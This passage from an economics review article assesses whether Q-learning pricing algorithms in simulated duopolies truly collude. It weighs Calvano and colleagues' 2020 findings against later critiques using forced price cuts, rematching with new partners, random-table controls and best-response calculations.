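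The distinction also casts doubt on one of the 2020 paper's robustness checks. Calvano and colleagues set all the starting estimates to a large constant, turned random exploration off, and reported that the algorithms then "learn to collude almost perfectly". They later blamed essentially this method for spurious collusion. The algorithms in that check were patient and had memory, so punishment may have supported some of their profit, but the same method yields high prices where punishment is impossible. The near-perfect outcome therefore cannot count as evidence of genuine collusion without a control run in which short-sighted algorithms start from the same estimates. The main result does not depend on this check. When the starting estimates were based on a rival that always charged the Nash price, the profit gain was lower than in the baseline but still well above 70 percent.

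## Whether the response to a price cut shows a punishment strategy

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, report that once a pair of algorithms has settled, a forced price rise sets off an aggressive price war, as a forced price cut does. They also report that algorithms sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and then punish departures from them.

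### Price wars after a price rise

A firm doesn't need to be deterred from raising its price. If both firms charge 1.78 and one raises its price to 1.93, its profit for the period falls from 0.323 to about 0.26, while its rival's rises to about 0.40. Responding to a price increase with a price war therefore makes little sense as a way to protect high prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed the finding in their 1,024 trained pairs. When they forced one algorithm up to the monopoly price, the rival cut its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51 in 960 pairs, and prices then returned to their old level. Calvano and colleagues had already noted in their 2020 online appendix that the response was harshest after large cuts and milder but still present after rises.

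Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that this is still genuine collusion, because a grim trigger also punishes price rises. But they admitted that the behavior is "puzzling". Their algorithms learn only by trial and error, without analyzing the market, so it is unclear why they would learn to punish a rise.

The reply is right about the definition. But if the algorithms charge low prices after almost any disturbance, the low price after a cut may be partly left over from early learning, rather than having developed because it deters cuts. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a rival who prices at random is 1.58, and early in a session each algorithm faces a rival that prices almost at random. An algorithm that rarely encounters a situation later on might keep charging about 1.58 in it, however that situation arose. In the 2020 experiment, the rival responded to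 a cut from 1.78 by charging about 1.54 on average, which is close to 1.58. In the 2026 replication, however, the rival's price fell by 0.30 on average, to about 1.47, so early learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The same pattern without an equilibrium

With 15 prices there are far too many strategy pairs to list. den Boer and colleagues therefore cut the market down to two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price. Last period's prices can then form only four situations, which gives 16 possible strategies per firm and 256 pairs. At a discount factor of 0.95 and with little random exploration, three of these pairs are equilibria, and in each of them both firms use the same strategy:

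- always charging the low price;
- grim trigger;
- win-stay-lose-shift, which charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period and the low price if they did not.

Under win-stay-lose-shift, a cut leads to one period of low prices from both firms and then a return to high prices.

In 1,000 simulated runs, 41 percent reached win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4 percent grim trigger and 3.6 percent constant low prices. The other 53 percent or so reached no equilibrium. Yet by the end both firms were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time. The two punishing equilibria, win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger, can account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points, so over 30 came from pairs that were not in a punishing equilibrium.

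This standard is stricter than the one behind the 2020 figure of 50.5 percent Nash equilibria. It requires a best response in every situation, including those that never arise in the algorithms' usual play, and Calvano and colleagues had conceded that their algorithms very rarely managed that. The timing of the algorithms' adoption of win-stay-lose-shift, a punishing strategy, also supports the 2020 paper. The strategy becomes an equilibrium only once fewer than about 29 percent of choices are random, which happened after 12,308 periods. Hardly any pairs played it before then, and many adopted it afterward.

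den Boer and colleagues also built a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium:

| Last period's prices | Firm A's next price | Firm B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| A low, B high | Low | Low |
| A high, B low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

Suppose the experimenters force A to cut its price. Both firms charge the low price in the next period and the high price in the one after. A's profit rises from 0.338 to 0.368, falls to 0.223, and then returns to 0.338. A gains 0.030 from the cut and then loses 0.109 after discounting, so the cut lowers its total profit. Calvano and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of collusion.

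The pair is not an equilibrium because B can undercut A without being punished. If B charges the low price, A keeps charging the high one, so B could earn 0.368 in every period from then on. B's price is high only because B has not found this opportunity. A is deterred from undercutting, however, because B punishes A's price cuts.

A forced cut by B would have exposed the problem. Calvano and colleagues forced only one algorithm in each session to cut its price, but the two start out identical, so the choice makes no difference on average. The cut was profitable in 6.4 percent of sessions. If the rate is the same for the other algorithm, at most about 13 percent of sessions can contain a firm that would have profited from that cut. Lopsided pairs like the one in the example were therefore uncommon in the 2020 experiment. The example still shows that one unprofitable cut does not prove that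 the algorithms are in equilibrium, because some other deviation might be profitable.

*Management Science* published a later version of the critique in June 2026. Its abstract emphasizes den Boer and colleagues' finding that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. The 2022 version explains that, at a discount factor of 0.95, a firm earns less than 0.1 percent of its total discounted profit after period 165, whereas the algorithms need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. This delay is a reason to doubt that a firm would gain from learning this way in a live market, but it doesn't affect what the algorithms do once they have settled.

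### New partners

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues rematched trained algorithms with new partners to see whether they would still collude. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent before further learning restored most of it, and they concluded that coordination was almost entirely specific to the pair. They report in the appendix that when random exploration was also switched back on, the new pairs reached a profit gain of 84 percent, and a forced price cut was again unprofitable in 93 percent of sessions.

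Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, switched learning off before pairing the algorithms with new partners, so that only what the algorithms had already learned could affect prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that the test used a version of the 2020 market with 20 prices. When the new partners came from sessions that differed only in their random numbers, prices returned to the Nash level on average. Eschenbaum and his coauthors called this overfitting, meaning that each algorithm had adapted too closely to the rival it trained with. High prices did carry over to new partners when each algorithm could see only its own last price. Such an algorithm cannot see a rival's price cut and so cannot respond to it, which means the high prices that carried over best did not depend on punishing rivals.

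Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same kind of test on 2,000 random matchings. They measure the outcome by prices instead of profits:

index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. It fell from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 with new ones. These values are lower than the 2020 profit gains for much the same outcomes because profit rises quickly just above the Nash price and hardly at all near the monopoly price. An index of 0.669 is a price of about 1.78, which gives a profit gain of roughly 87 percent if both firms charge it. An index of 0.134 is a price of about 1.53 and a profit gain of roughly 22 percent, close to the 20 percent that Calvano and colleagues found.

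The two studies therefore agree on the facts but describe them differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe collusion as a convention that a pair keeps, not a strategy that either algorithm has. Their best evidence is that the index fell just as far, to 0.138, when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price. They averaged the index over all 225 starting situations. Two algorithms that both hold a price of 1.78 would stay there if they started there, but from most other situations they evidently fail to return to it together.

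This makes it doubtful that either algorithm has a general ability to restore high prices, but the original pair may still have been colluding. Human cartels are also arrangements between particular firms, and a member that moved to another industry would have to work out new terms.

### Whether the return to high prices means anything

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 914 of the 1,024 pairs, or 89 percent, play reached a single resting point, either one pair of prices or one price cycle, from all 225 situations. This agrees with the 92 percent in the 2020 graph of strategies. Calvano and colleagues saw the single resting point as a sign of robust cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that it makes the return of prices after a cut meaningless, since prices in such a pair would return after any disturbance.

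To find out how much of the return to earlier prices is due to training, they repeated the forced cut on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random numbers. Even random tables have resting points, because with two fixed strategies and 225 possible situations, prices must eventually settle into a repeating sequence.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Prices returned exactly after a forced cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
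| Average time to return | 5.1 periods | 14.1 periods |
| Situations leading to the main resting point | 99.3% | 77.5% |

Prices returned after a cut in 70 percent of cases even without any learning, so the return is weak evidence of a punishment scheme. Training made the return faster and more reliable, and brought prices back to a higher level. A closer test of deterrence would compare how often the cut loses money with and without training, which depends on how prices move before they return.

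A single resting point is also compatible with real punishment. Win-stay-lose-shift, one of the two punishing equilibria in the two-price market, leads back to high prices from all four situations. It deters cuts because firms earn low profits for a period before high prices return. So the resting point explains why prices return, but it doesn't show whether the low prices in between keep the firms from cutting.

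The overshooting after small cuts, which Calvano and colleagues considered difficult to explain mechanically, is no better evidence of intent. The rival's price also fell after the forced price rises, from 1.78 to about 1.51, although nobody had undercut it. A rule that treats every unfamiliar situation alike can make prices fall before they recover.

### Punishment without recognizing a rival

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also switched off learning in the trained algorithms and ran them against a scripted opponent that played grim trigger, cooperating until it was undercut and then charging the Nash price for ever. Of the 2,048 algorithms, 1,577 (77 percent) undercut it within four periods. The researchers conclude that the algorithms have no working model of their opponent. They also wrote punishment rules by hand in a table of the same size, which shows that the algorithms' tables could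 have held such a rule if the algorithms had learned one.

The other results make the 77 percent less surprising. Settled prices differ from pair to pair, so the opponent's high price was probably unfamiliar to most algorithms. An algorithm that responds to nearly every unfamiliar situation with a low price would undercut this opponent too. The test shows that the algorithms cannot identify an unfamiliar opponent's high price as an offer to cooperate, but a punishment scheme requires much less than that.

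A grim trigger is a fixed rule that reacts to last period's prices, so its response doesn't depend on intentions either. It meets Harrington's definition because it makes departures unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a trigger rule may respond to every kind of departure. Under Harrington's definition, the objections about price rises and unfamiliar opponents weaken the evidence for a punishment scheme but do not rule one out. The more serious question is whether departing from the high price is unprofitable.

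### The most profitable deviation

A firm that knew its rival's strategy could do better than a one-period cut by planning a series of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held each rival's strategy fixed and calculated the best plan exactly. On average, this plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already playing a best response, and both algorithms were doing so in only one pair.

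They had trained their algorithms for a fixed two million periods, restarting from a random situation every 10,000. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule instead, the average gain was 10.4 percent. Five pairs is a small sample, but the drop suggests that incomplete training explains part of the larger figure.

The average gain of 17.5 percent is large. At the common settled price of 1.78, a firm that undercut a rival who never reacted would earn at most 0.355 per period instead of 0.323, or 10 percent more. A firm can gain more than that if it was earning less than its rival before, or if it can steer the rival into situations where the rival charges more than usual. The size of the average suggests that many of the best plans steer the rival this way, exploiting poorly trained parts of its table as well as avoiding punishment.

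Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the poor shape to fading exploration. As random choices become rare, the algorithms visit little besides their settled prices and nearby situations, so the rest of the table is no longer corrected. The researchers predicted that a finer price grid would weaken coordination, and the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. But an index of 0.24 means a price of about 1.58, the best price against a random rival, and nearly all pairs ended up there. With 200 prices, the table has eight million entries, four times the number of training periods. These algorithms had probably learned very little, so their low prices are poor evidence about collusion. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices and training that continued until behavior was stable.

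Both the 17.5 percent and the 10.4 percent are far above the 0.2 percent that Calvano and colleagues reported as the average payoff forgone on path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the two calculations measure different things. As they read the 2020 procedure, it measures how much an algorithm could gain by changing one price and then going back to its learned strategy, while their own calculation lets the algorithm keep deviating. A firm might be unable to gain from any single price change on path but still gain from a longer series of changes.

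The 2020 wording mostly suggests that the check covered more than single changes. In the online appendix, Calvano and colleagues define the loss by comparison with the "maximum theoretical payoff" from a best response to the rival's strategy, which would cover plans of any length. The equation given earlier for the equilibrium check uses this definition. They also conclude in the article that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit the trained algorithms, and a check of single changes could not support that conclusion.

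The article describes the calculation as solving a system of linear equations, which favors the 2026 reading. The equations are linear if the algorithm's own later choices are held fixed, as in a check of single changes. Finding a full best response requires picking the highest value in each future situation, which makes the equations nonlinear.

The numbers also fit that reading. Calvano and colleagues put the average loss over all 225 situations at 1.8 percent. If that is the gain from a single better choice, a plan that made such a gain in every period could add up to 36 percent, because a constant stream is worth 20 periods' profit. That is more than enough to allow a gain of 10.4 percent. If 0.2 percent is instead the gain from the best possible plan, the two studies contradict each other, and the stopping rule cannot be the reason.

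The published descriptions don't settle the dispute, and the 2023 reply came too early to address it. Running both calculations on the same trained tables would settle it. The original programs are public, in *Data and Code for: Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (2020), and Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, has translated them into Python and confirmed the high profits and the price war.

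If the 2020 check covered only single changes, the finding that half the sessions were Nash equilibria no longer stands, and a clever competitor could profit from undercutting these algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would then have good grounds for calling the deterrence incomplete, since it would work against a one-period cut but not against a competitor's most profitable plan. They suggest that the pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each side's expectations are correct for the situations that arise in play and are never tested in others.

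Their further claim, that prices stay high because deviation is never tried, is too strong for the learning phase. In the 2020 experiment, random exploration alone tried each price in each situation about 20 times on average, so the algorithms often experienced single price cuts and the low profits that followed. They rarely experienced a long, coordinated series of deviations. The response to a cut could therefore have helped to keep prices high while the algorithms were learning, even if it would not deter an opponent who could calculate the best plan.
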